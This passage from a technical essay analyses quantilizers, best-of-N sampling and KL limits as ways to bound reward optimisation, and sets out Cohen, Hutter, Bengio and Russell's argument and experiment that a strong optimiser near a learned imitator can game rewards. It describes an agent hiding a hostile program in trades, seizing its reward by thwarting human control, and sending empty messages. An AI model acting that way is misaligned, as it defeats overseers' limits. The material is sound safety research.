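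Nobody has built such a system, and people disagree about whether anyone can. Those who doubt it think that human learning over months involves something like reinforcement learning, which a network can't reproduce just by predicting the results. If they are right, a pure imitator will remain less capable than the people it copies at the work developers most want to automate, and developers will be tempted to add a reward.

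## The case for limited optimisation from a trusted policy

A developer can use a reward without maximising it, by having the system choose among the things a trusted person might do and favour those that score well. If this preference is mild, actions the person would almost never take should stay rare, while the average result improves on the person's own. How much protection this gives depends on how "mild" is defined, and the main definitions differ enormously. To compare them, this section treats the reference model ρ as the trusted distribution itself, with every probability known exactly. In practice, developers have only a learned approximation, which raises separate problems.

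### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one definition in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of it, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative to such a maximiser, the quantilizer, needs a trusted distribution ρ over actions, a proxy reward and a fraction q. It chooses an action in four steps:

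1. Rank all the actions by expected proxy reward.
2. Start at the top and go down the list, adding up the actions' probabilities under ρ, until the total reaches q.
3. If the last action would take the total past q, count only as much of its probability as fits.
4. Pick one of the counted actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for it.

The last step divides the counted probabilities by q so that they sum to one. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates ρ, and as q approaches zero it always takes the best-scoring action that ρ could produce.

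In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a trusted trader has four possible actions and very occasionally manipulates the market.

| Action | Probability under ρ | Profit | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an index fund | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebalance the portfolio | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade on careful research | 0.0999 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Cause a crash and bet on it | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
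| Average profit | 1.6 | | 4.1 | 5.0 | 13.6 |

A maximiser causes the crash every time. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 more than doubles the trader's average profit and causes a crash once in a thousand decisions.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. By construction, the quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its trusted probability:

π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

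E_π[c] ≤ E_ρ[c]/q

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 for everything else, the same limits apply to the probability of disaster. The proof doesn't use the proxy reward, so the limits hold however badly the designers chose it.

Quantilizers also get the most expected proxy reward of any policy with this guarantee. Suppose a policy must keep its expected cost within 1/q times the trusted policy's for every possible non-negative cost. One such cost falls only on a single action, so the policy can't give that action more than 1/q times its trusted probability. The same limit applies to every other action. To get the most proxy reward within these limits, the policy raises the best action to its limit, then the next best, until the probability runs out, which is what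 a quantilizer does. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a short introduction on a web forum, considers this optimality result the important part of Taylor's work, since staying near a safe policy was a familiar idea and ordinary chatbot training already does it.

The theorem does not show how to choose q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that agents face because they are part of the world they act in, compares q to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 more than triples the average profit. All of the increase comes from crashes, but a developer who looked only at profits would see steady progress.

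Theory offers some support for a safe level of optimisation between none and unlimited. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves a result called Goldilocks' Law, under which an agent softly constrained to stay close to a base policy can use an imperfect proxy to improve on present performance. Developers still have to find the right amount of optimisation pressure.

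### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling gives nearly the same protection and is much easier to run. It draws N outputs from ρ, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The result can be a disaster only if at least one of the N draws is. If each draw has probability s of being a disaster, the probability that at least one is can't exceed N·s. The same reasoning applies to any event, so best-of-N multiplies an event's probability by at most N, whatever the scores are.

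The exact probabilities are also known. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, assume that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from ρ scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y when all N draws do, so

π(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

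F(y) − F⁻(y) then equals ρ(y), so the ratio π(y)/ρ(y) expands into a sum of N terms, each between 0 and 1. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proves that the ratio stays between 0 and N even with tied scores. *BOND* (2024), a method for training a model to reproduce the results of best-of-N, derives a similar sum.

Best-of-10 thus has the same ceiling as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but approaches it gradually. When individual outputs are all improbable, best-of-10 makes an output at the 50th percentile about 0.02 times as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and one at the very top almost 10 times as likely. The quantilizer makes every output in the top tenth 10 times as likely and never produces the rest, which gets somewhat more reward under the same ceiling. Best-of-10 beats a fresh draw from ρ about 91% of the time,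 compared with 95% for the quantilizer.

The ceiling also does little to limit ordinary errors in the score. An error that occurs in 5% of draws can make up most of the selected outputs at N = 75 without exceeding the ceiling. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. It reports that, as N grows, best-of-N increasingly picks movements whose predicted scores are too high.

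People disagree about how practical quantilizers are. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and one participant in a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Yet commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* point out that anyone with a trusted language model can sample from it, estimate the score at the chosen percentile and reject outputs that score lower. This method needs no training, but keeping only the top fraction q of outputs takes about 1/q draws for each accepted output, or about a million draws when q is one in a million.

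### Experiments on reward gaming

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ran an early test in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, using a small grid on which an agent walks from tile to tile. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and a corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, got stuck on the corrupt tile. A quantilising agent earned about as much displayed reward and much more true reward, though with more variance. As an illustration, an agent that divided its time evenly among four goal tiles and the corrupt one would average 0.92 in displayed reward and 0.72 in true reward.

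Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, added human demonstrations and harder tasks. He split true performance into the explicit reward U, which the agent receives, and a hidden part I, which the designers left out. The demonstrations must be adequate, meaning that the hidden part averages at least −k over them. If the hidden part is never positive, Taylor's bound becomes

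E_π[U + I] ≥ E_π[U] − k/q

With k = 0.1, moving from imitation to q = 0.1 can raise the hidden loss from 0.1 to 1, so the move is guaranteed to be a net improvement only if it adds more than 0.9 to the explicit reward.

Carey also proved that the guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Suppose nurses do an unrecorded kindness worth 10 points on half their shifts and make an unrecorded mistake that loses 10 on the other half. The hidden part averages zero, so the demonstrations look adequate. But if the nurses see the most patients on the shifts with mistakes, a quantilizer that ranks shifts by patients seen, with q = 0.5, loses 10 points on every shift, because it keeps the mistakes without the kindnesses that offset them. With no limit on hidden rewards in either direction, only exact imitation has a guaranteed floor. If hidden losses have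 a limit and hidden gains don't, either imitation or full maximisation gives a better floor than a quantilizer.

He then built three tasks by changing the rewards of standard simulated environments. In each, a reinforcement learning agent scored well on the explicit reward but did badly at the real task.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Explicit reward | True performance | What the reinforcement learner did |
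|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score, less a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey recorded the Mountain Car demonstrations himself, and he and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper ones. The pinball games came from a public data set. To make each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by explicit reward and trained a network by behavioural cloning on the top fraction q, with values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. He also trained an imitator on all the demonstrations as a second baseline.

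The quantilizers achieved higher true performance than the reinforcement learners in all three tasks, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger q were hardly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too generous.

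The results also don't follow the theory. Video Pinball is the only task in which the hidden part is never positive, so quantilizers should have done best there, but they did best in Hopper, where leaning forward was correlated with good performance among the human players. Carey is cautious about the guarantees in practice because the quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations instead of the full distribution, and each network only approximated its intended quantilizer. Shortage of data may have made both problems worse, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. In that task, lowering q didn't clearly raise the explicit reward. The experiment is good evidence that copying high-scoring people leads to less gaming than maximising their score, but weak evidence that copying them is better than copying everyone.

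### What a KL budget guarantees

Developers of language models usually limit KL(π||ρ) instead of the largest ratio between the two distributions. A KL limit also bounds the probability of rare events, but far less tightly than a limit on the ratio does.

Take any event that has probability s under ρ and p under π. The chain rule for KL divergence works for any way of dividing an outcome into stages, so let the first stage be whether the event happens and the second stage be everything else about the outcome. The first stage contributes p·ln(p/s) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−s)), and the second can't contribute less than zero. If the total is within a budget K, then

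K ≥ p·ln(p/s) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−s))

No better general limit exists, because a policy can reach this one exactly by making the event happen with probability p and otherwise copying ρ.

Suppose the event is a disaster with a probability of one in a billion under ρ. Solving the inequality for p gives the highest probability that each budget permits:

| KL budget (nats) | Highest probability of the disaster |
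|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 5.9 | 31.5% |
| 10 | 52% |

Best-of-1,000 also has a KL divergence from ρ of about 5.9 nats. This figure comes from the formula ln n − (n−1)/n, which gives 6.91 − 1.00, or 5.91 nats, for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which earlier papers had quoted as the exact divergence of best-of-n, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every output is very improbable, as long texts usually are, but it can be far too high otherwise. For a model with only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

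So two policies can have the same KL divergence and very different risks. Best-of-1,000 raises the probability of the disaster to at most one in a million, but another policy with the same divergence could cause it 31.5% of the time. This is possible because KL divergence is an average of log ratios. Under best-of-1,000, no log ratio exceeds ln 1,000, or 6.9. The other policy has a log ratio of 19.6 on the disaster and −0.4 on everything else, which average to 5.9 when weighted by that policy's probabilities.

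A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a KL divergence of up to 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000, but still limits the probability of the disaster to one in a million. A developer using only a KL budget would have to set it at about six millionths of a nat to guarantee the same limit, which would leave no room for useful optimisation.

### What the exact penalised optimum guarantees

The 31.5% figure describes the worst policy within the budget, and training might not favour that policy. The optimum under a KL penalty is ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) under ρ, so it makes a disaster more likely only to the extent that the disaster earns reward.

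If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, the exponential is at most exp(1/λ) and Z is at least 1. Penalised training, if carried out perfectly, therefore multiplies the probability of any event by at most exp(1/λ).

At λ = 0.1 this factor is exp(10), about 22,000, so the probability of the one-in-a-billion disaster stays below one in 45,000. The limit is usually tighter, because Z is also at least exp(m/λ), where m is the average reward under ρ. If the trusted policy earns 0.5 on average, an event can become at most exp(5), or about 150, times as likely.

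A bound on the KL divergence alone would allow a much larger risk. The optimum must do at least as well on the penalised objective as ρ, whose penalty is zero. Since the reward can rise by at most 1, the divergence can't exceed 1/λ, or 10 nats. A policy within 10 nats of ρ could still cause the disaster 52% of the time. The protection therefore comes mainly from the bounded reward and the exact form of the optimum, rather than from the size of the KL divergence.

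The ceiling rises quickly as the penalty shrinks. At λ = 0.05 the factor is about 485 million, which would allow the disaster almost half the time. At λ = 0.04 it exceeds 70 billion, and the ceiling no longer limits the disaster's probability. If the reward has no upper limit, there is no ceiling at any λ.

Imperfect training also weakens the guarantee. A policy's shortfall on the penalised objective equals λ times its KL divergence from the optimum, so a policy that falls short by 0.1 at λ = 0.1 is one nat away. If the optimum has a disaster probability of one in 45,000, a policy one nat away could have a disaster probability of 13%. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment showed that a shortfall can realistically occur, although nothing about ordinary training errors would make them concentrate on disasters.

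A developer can avoid training errors by sampling instead of training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a method that draws n outputs from ρ and picks one at random with weights proportional to exp(r/λ). As n grows, the method's output distribution approaches the penalised optimum, and the divergence of the optimum from that distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At λ = 0.1 this bound is 5,506/n, so it falls to one nat with about 5,500 draws and to a hundredth of a nat with 550,000. Because the method always returns one of its n draws, it can't multiply any event's probability by more than n, even when n is too small for a good approximation.

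### Risks that build up over many decisions

These limits apply to a single choice, but an agent makes many. If it quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of five actions can become 10⁵ times as likely as under ρ. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that Taylor's ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

One of Taylor's examples is a program that buys or sells a single share every minute. Under the trusted distribution each choice is a coin flip, so no policy can more than double the probability of either. Suppose, however, that another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. The agent could then trade in a sequence that encodes a hostile AI. Each trade would look ordinary, even though coin flips would almost never produce the whole sequence.

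A developer can respond by quantilizing whole plans. If a plan covers a year of trading, the factor 1/q applies to the entire year, including any message the trades form together. This performs much worse, since choosing the best of a thousand year-long plans improves each day's decisions much less than choosing the best of a thousand actions every day.

Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, takes another approach for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward at each step. She assumes that the unknown cost is a penalty added to the reward at each step. The agent can then quantilize its behaviour over the whole process. Kosoy gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the right policy, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The assumption is reasonable for harms such as wear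 on a machine or small financial losses, but it doesn't hold in the trading example, where no single trade does any harm.

A KL budget for the agent's whole lifetime does cover that example. An agent that always spelled out a million chosen bits would use about 693,000 nats, so a lifetime budget of 10 nats limits the probability of doing so to at most about 1 in 69,300. A budget of 10 nats per day would be useless, because the total would grow with every day of trading. But a lifetime budget of 10 nats spread over a million decisions averages only a hundred-thousandth of a nat per decision, so the agent would behave almost exactly like its demonstrator.

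### Dangerous actions that are already common

All these guarantees cap harm at a multiple of the trusted policy's own rate of harm, so they are weak if that rate is high. Suppose 1% of the pitches that trusted salespeople make are misleading, and misleading pitches sell best. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will then mislead every customer. The theorem allows this because its cap is 1/q = 100 times the trusted rate, which here is 100%.

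Raising q to 0.1 lowers the share of misleading pitches to 10% but also reduces sales somewhat. Leaving out the very top and sampling from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile helps if the designers know that the worst actions have the highest scores. Without that knowledge, they have no more reason to suspect the skipped actions than the others. Any band that contains a tenth of the trusted distribution has the same worst-case factor of 10, and a lower band yields less reward.

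The same weakness affects whether a quantilizer might hand its task over to a maximiser, which would be an effective way to get a high score. MIRI replies that this is unlikely as long as delegating to a maximiser counts as bizarre under the trusted distribution. It probably does for a shopkeeper, but software engineers routinely write programs that maximise a score, so a quantilizer based on them could do it often. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

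### Tasks that the trusted policy almost never completes

A limit that makes disasters rare also makes unusual successes rare. If ρ writes a correct proof of some hard theorem once in a trillion attempts, best-of-1,000 will succeed at most once in a billion. To succeed half the time, a quantilizer would need a q of at most about two in a trillion. It could then multiply an outcome's probability by up to 500 billion, so its guarantee would no longer rule out the one-in-a-billion disaster. Similarly, raising the proof's probability to one half takes a KL budget of at least 13.1 nats, and a policy with that budget could cause the disaster 66% of the time.

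Success takes far fewer attempts when the task is broken into steps. Suppose the proof has twelve steps and ρ gets each one right one time in ten, independently of the others. If a computer can check each step reliably, it can draw 50 attempts per step and keep a correct one. It then completes the whole proof about 94% of the time, using 600 attempts instead of something like a trillion. This is a realistic way to get much better work out of a trusted model. However, selecting among 50 attempts at each of twelve steps can multiply the probability of some sequences by 50¹², or more than 10²⁰, so risks can again build up over many decisions. Safety then depends mostly on the reliable check at each step rather than on the limit on departure from ρ.

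Developers could instead look for a better trusted distribution, for example one based on mathematicians who find such a proof once in a hundred attempts. Best-of-1,000 would then nearly always succeed, and the probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster would rise to at most one in a million. This works only if the disaster is as rare among the experts as among the original demonstrators, and if developers know the experts' probabilities accurately even for actions no expert has ever taken.

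## The case that a KL limit toward a learned imitator fails with strong optimisers

A limit on how far a model can depart from a trusted policy fully protects developers only if they know how probable each action is under that policy, including actions nobody has ever taken. In practice, they have only an imitator that learned from a finite record, and its probabilities for unfamiliar actions are guesses.

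Cohen and Hutter argue that plain imitation is probably safe, but they think these guesses make an imitator a poor reference model for a system trained for reward. They made this argument with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a 2024 preprint published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. They argue that a strong optimiser can seek out behaviour that people would never produce but that a careful imitator can't rule out. A KL limit loose enough to permit useful work may be too loose to prevent that behaviour.

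### Close to the imitator, infinitely far from the person

Take the careful bookkeeper τ again, who never deletes the ledger, and an imitator ρ that gives deletion a probability of 0.5%. Training for reward then produces a policy π that deletes the ledger 5% of the time. The divergences, in nats, are

KL(τ||ρ) = ln(1/0.995) = 0.005

KL(π||ρ) = 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.005) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.995) = 0.071

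KL(π||τ) = ∞

The imitator imitates the bookkeeper very well, and the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most a tenth of a nat, yet the policy regularly does something the bookkeeper never does.

Proposition 1 of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* generalises the example. The policy's and the demonstrator's divergences from the imitator can both be arbitrarily small while the policy's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. The proof uses a policy identical to the imitator. Suppose both take the forbidden action, which the demonstrator never takes, with probability ε/2 for some small ε. Then the policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the demonstrator's is less than ε.

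An infinite KL(π||τ) therefore doesn't prove that a policy is dangerous. The divergence is also infinite for an imitator that deletes one ledger in a trillion when the demonstrator never deletes any. Imitation training controls only KL(τ||ρ), and a KL limit controls only KL(π||ρ). In practice, developers can't work out from these two quantities how often the policy will do what the demonstrator never would, unless they also know the probability ρ gives to each forbidden action.

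Even a well-built imitator can give deletion a probability of 0.5%. If a Bayesian starts by treating every deletion rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then sees the bookkeeper leave the ledger alone n times, the correct probability of deletion the next time is 1/(n + 2). That is 0.5% after 198 occasions and about one in a million after a million. More data shrinks the error in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, which are the subject of the paper's main theorem, the imitator has few relevant occasions to learn from and should be unsure again.

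### Prediction with every possible program

The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which averages over all possible programs. Christiano's argument about malign programs is based on the same method. Here, each program gives probabilities for the next symbol. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, and each time a symbol arrives, the program's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave that symbol.

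As in Christiano's argument, a program that has matched an honest one so far keeps its weight relative to the honest one, whatever it predicts for the future. That weight may be very small, but the program always remains part of the average.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, the same measure used in Wei Dai's comparison of real and simulated worlds. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list the flips. Similarly, K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes a utility function U, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that reads a history and determines whether an event E has happened. Changing the programming language changes these lengths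 by at most a constant.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but the four researchers use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction. They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

In this set-up, a history alternates between actions and observations, and trusted people took the first k actions. "Trusted" means only that these people would avoid the particular disasters being considered. The reference model ρ is the Bayesian imitator, a Solomonoff predictor that continues the history. After the first k actions, an agent takes over and chooses actions to maximise a utility between 0 and 1 over a lifetime of m steps. Its total KL divergence from ρ over that lifetime must stay within a limit, whatever it observes.

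### A twin for every hypothesis

An event is unprecedented if it hasn't happened anywhere in the history so far. The paper gives the example of an event in which the agent's next action will probably cause an email to reach the White House. For a language model whose training text ends in 2026, another example would be that the date is 2027 or later.

For any program s in the mixture, such as one that predicts the trusted people very well, we can write a second program, s′. It runs s until E has happened, then searches for a policy with utility above v and predicts that policy's actions. The target v can be set as close as we like to the highest available utility.

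1. The twin is longer than s by at most Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(stopping number) + d. The stopping number tells the search when it has reached v, and d is a constant.
2. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of s.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. The data multiply both weights by the same factors, so the ratio between them never changes.
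4. Every program in the mixture has such a twin. When E happens for the first time, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. All the twins now predict the same reward-seeking policy, π_v. For any sequence of actions a, the imitator therefore satisfies ρ(a) ≥ 2^−Δ · π_v(a).
6. The log ratio between π_v and ρ never exceeds Δ · ln 2, so its average doesn't either, and KL(π_v||ρ) is at most Δ bits.

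By Theorem 1, after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest available utility while staying within Δ bits of the imitator. The bound doesn't depend on how the trusted people behave. Even an enormous record of perfect conduct is no evidence against a hypothesis that agrees with the record and differs only afterwards.

In the 2024 preprint, the bound is Δ divided by log 2. With natural logarithms, the proof gives Δ multiplied by log 2, which is 0.69 nats per bit instead of 1.44. The printed bound is true, but about twice as loose as necessary.

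Most of Δ is small. A utility function that adds up rewards takes a very short program, and the constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The stopping number is harder to keep short. The program needs one because the search can't calculate utilities exactly and gets only a rising series of lower estimates, scaled by the probability of the history so far. But anyone constructing a twin can pick a convenient number, such as a power of two. If the history has a probability of around 2^−1,000,000,000, the exponent takes about 40 bits in a standard code, which is enough to reach at least half of the highest available utility. Seven more bits bring the target to within 1% of that maximum.

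The theorem does not establish that high utility is dangerous, so the argument needs a separate premise. The paper considers a case where the utility is a sum of rewards and the agent is clever enough to see that it could thwart human control and permanently set its own reward to the maximum. If only strategies of this kind earn nearly maximal reward permanently, then any budget above Δ bits allows one. The best policy within the budget must do at least as well as π_v, so it will be unsafe too.

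### Total KL and KL per token

The switch adds KL only once, so it is hard to see in an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the twins are 100 bits longer than the originals, and that each action in the reward-seeking plan has a probability of 1/1,024 under the ordinary hypotheses and 1 under the twins. The first nine actions add 10 bits of KL each. Each one is also evidence for the twins, and multiplies their relative weight by 1,024. The tenth action adds 9 bits, the eleventh adds 1 bit, and the twelfth adds about a thousandth of a bit. By then the twins dominate the imitator's prediction, so it gives the plan's next actions a probability close to 1. After a million steps, the agent's total would still be 100 bits, or 69 nats.

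A limit of 0.01 nats per token, which a developer might regard as strict, allows 1,000 nats over a task of 100,000 tokens. That is more than fourteen times what the 100-bit switch uses, and even a switch that took 1,400 bits to describe would fit. Spread over the whole task, the 100-bit switch averages 0.0007 nats per token, so the policy would seem unusually close to its reference to a developer who monitored only the average.

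The lifetime KL divergence is a sum over steps, and steps where the agent copies the imitator exactly add nothing to it. The agent can therefore behave like the trusted people until an unprecedented event and still have the full KL limit available when the event comes.

A small lifetime budget makes the switch rarer but doesn't rule it out. With 10 nats, the agent could randomise when the event occurs and switch one time in seven, since a seventh of 69 nats is just under 10. A strict cap on each token would constrain the agent more. If no token may diverge by more than 0.01 nats, the agent can raise an action's probability from 0.1% to only about 0.8%, so it can't reliably take ten such actions in a row. But the same cap would stop the agent from choosing an unusual word or move that happened to be right, which is most of what training for reward is supposed to achieve.

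Unlike a KL budget, a KL penalty limits how much more likely any behaviour can become at the exact optimum, provided rewards are bounded. If the agent's reward over its whole lifetime lies between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.1, a switch to which the imitator gives a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would stay below one in 10²⁵. But an agent that collects a reward at every step can accumulate far more than 1. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for the 69-nat switch is about 7, so the agent benefits from switching once that brings in more than about 7 extra points of reward over its lifetime. A penalty that looks adequate for short tasks can therefore fail on long ones with the same λ.

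A cap on the ratio of probabilities works better than either. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 can make the switch at most 1,000 times as likely as it is under the imitator, so if the imitator's probability really is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the switch will never happen in practice. But the proof gives 2^−Δ only as a minimum, and the imitator's probability may be much higher. The cap also doesn't help against an error as common as deleting the ledger, to which the imitator gives a probability of 0.5%. The paper does defend KL divergence against total variation distance, which performs worse even with a perfect imitator.

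### Why more data helps so slowly

A longer record makes the imitator better at predicting people. It also contains more events, so those that remain unprecedented take more bits to describe, which raises K(E) and the KL divergence that the switch requires. One might hope that with enough data this divergence would exceed any limit developers want to allow.

Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm, the logarithm of the logarithm, and so on.

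The proof relies on simple events of the form "the history is now T steps long". Each happens exactly once, and some values of T have much shorter descriptions than others. After a million steps, step 2²⁰ is still to come, and a program can specify it by the exponent 20, which has five binary digits. After a billion billion steps, step 2⁶⁰ is still to come, and its exponent has six binary digits. A trillion times as much data therefore lengthens the description by one bit, or 0.69 nats.

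More ordinary events follow a similar pattern. The paper compares the simplest unprecedented event of a reader's past month with the simplest one from their second month of life. The recent event takes longer to describe, but not much longer given the years of experience in between. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous data sets and still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time.

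A weakness of the proposition is that the simplest event still to come may be extremely far away. Step 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to describe, but no agent will reach it. Using powers of two mostly fixes this, because the next one is never further away than the current length of the history.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a different design, in which an agent hands control to a mentor when it expects trouble, and finds the same slowness. The agent needs to become confident that its rewards will never turn negative. With a Solomonoff prior, confidence in a claim about the entire future can grow more slowly than any computable function. The agent usually becomes confident about the near future much earlier.

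Near-term confidence makes an imitator safer when it acts alone, but does much less to constrain an optimiser with a KL budget. If better data make a switch in the next hour a thousand times less probable, the imitator is a thousand times less likely to make it by chance. The KL penalty for switching depends on the logarithm of that probability, so the optimiser needs only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, more nats to make the switch. This is why Cohen and Hutter can think an imitator safe to run by itself and unsafe as the reference for a strong optimiser.

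### A teacher who learns to say nothing

To find out whether anything similar happens in a real language model, the four researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, was the reference model and also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a separate classifier rated how positive the reply's sentiment was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

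A student's cheerfulness is a plausible sign of good teaching as long as the teacher behaves normally. But like many rewards, it isn't something anyone would want a system to maximise.

The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence but couldn't tune it. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and when they raised the penalty, the agent never learned anything. They then built a policy that can't exceed a set KL budget for the conversation. At each token, the network chooses what share of the remaining budget to use, and the program blends the network's distribution with Mixtral's so that the divergence equals that amount. The researchers raised the budget gradually from zero to its final value over the first half of the 6 million training steps.

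They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. This is defensible, since the theory is about strong optimisers, but it means the results, from three agents at each budget, describe what happens when optimisation succeeds.

The 20-nat agents learned to send empty messages. The student usually answered an empty message with another, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. That is mediocre for a single reply, but empty exchanges use so few tokens that many more fit into a conversation. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, six fit, for a total of 5.4, while 32 empty exchanges of 8 tokens fit in the same space and earn 0.5 each, for a total of 16. The agents also switched from double to single line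 spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

As in the theorem, most of the divergence fell on the first few replies, while the agents were establishing the pattern. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. The change of line spacing also added divergence only once. A 10-nat budget was too small for the agents to adopt the new spacing or guarantee silence, but they used nearly all of it moving in that direction and had moderate success.

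The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. Its preferences ran against the more heavily optimised agent in every comparison.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agents | Base model, 84.7% (±4.1) | Base model, 71.0% (±5.1) |
| Base model against 20-nat agents | Base model, 88.7% (±3.6) | Base model, 96.0% (±2.2) |
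| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% (±4.3) | 10-nat agents, 85.7% (±4.0) |

They also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, empty replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents. At the same average divergence per token, the 20-nat agents trained on 512 tokens gave far more empty replies than the 10-nat agents trained on 256. The researchers advise anyone who fine-tunes a language model to track the total KL divergence.

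This experiment with an ordinary language model is good evidence for the one-off KL penalty, but weaker evidence about the gap between imitator and demonstrator. The researchers argue that 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and that surely fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If so, the agents stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but were further than that from real conversations. This is only an estimate, because nobody can measure the divergence from real conversations. Mixtral's demonstrator also includes whoever wrote any of the text in its training data, which may contain broken transcripts and blank templates. In a real document with five empty turns in a row, the sixth is probably empty too, so even under a perfect model of the data, continued silence would incur only a small KL penalty. The experiment therefore can't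 distinguish an imitator's mistake from something the demonstrator really does, but rarely.

The experiment also leaves one step of the theoretical argument untested, as the researchers acknowledge. The theorem relies on the fact that a program can describe a policy as "whatever earns the most reward", which is short even when the resulting behaviour is intricate. Silence is simple behaviour to begin with, so it doesn't test this step. An agent that found an elaborate way to please the student, with a similarly small KL divergence, would have tested it.

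### Whether the argument carries over to neural networks

The proof relies on Solomonoff induction having unlimited computing power. Each twin contains a search over policies that would take longer than the age of the universe to finish, and the imitator runs all of these searches to predict the agent's next action. A neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If that isn't enough to compute the agent's plan, the network can't give high probability to the plan's next step, however short the description "maximise reward" is.

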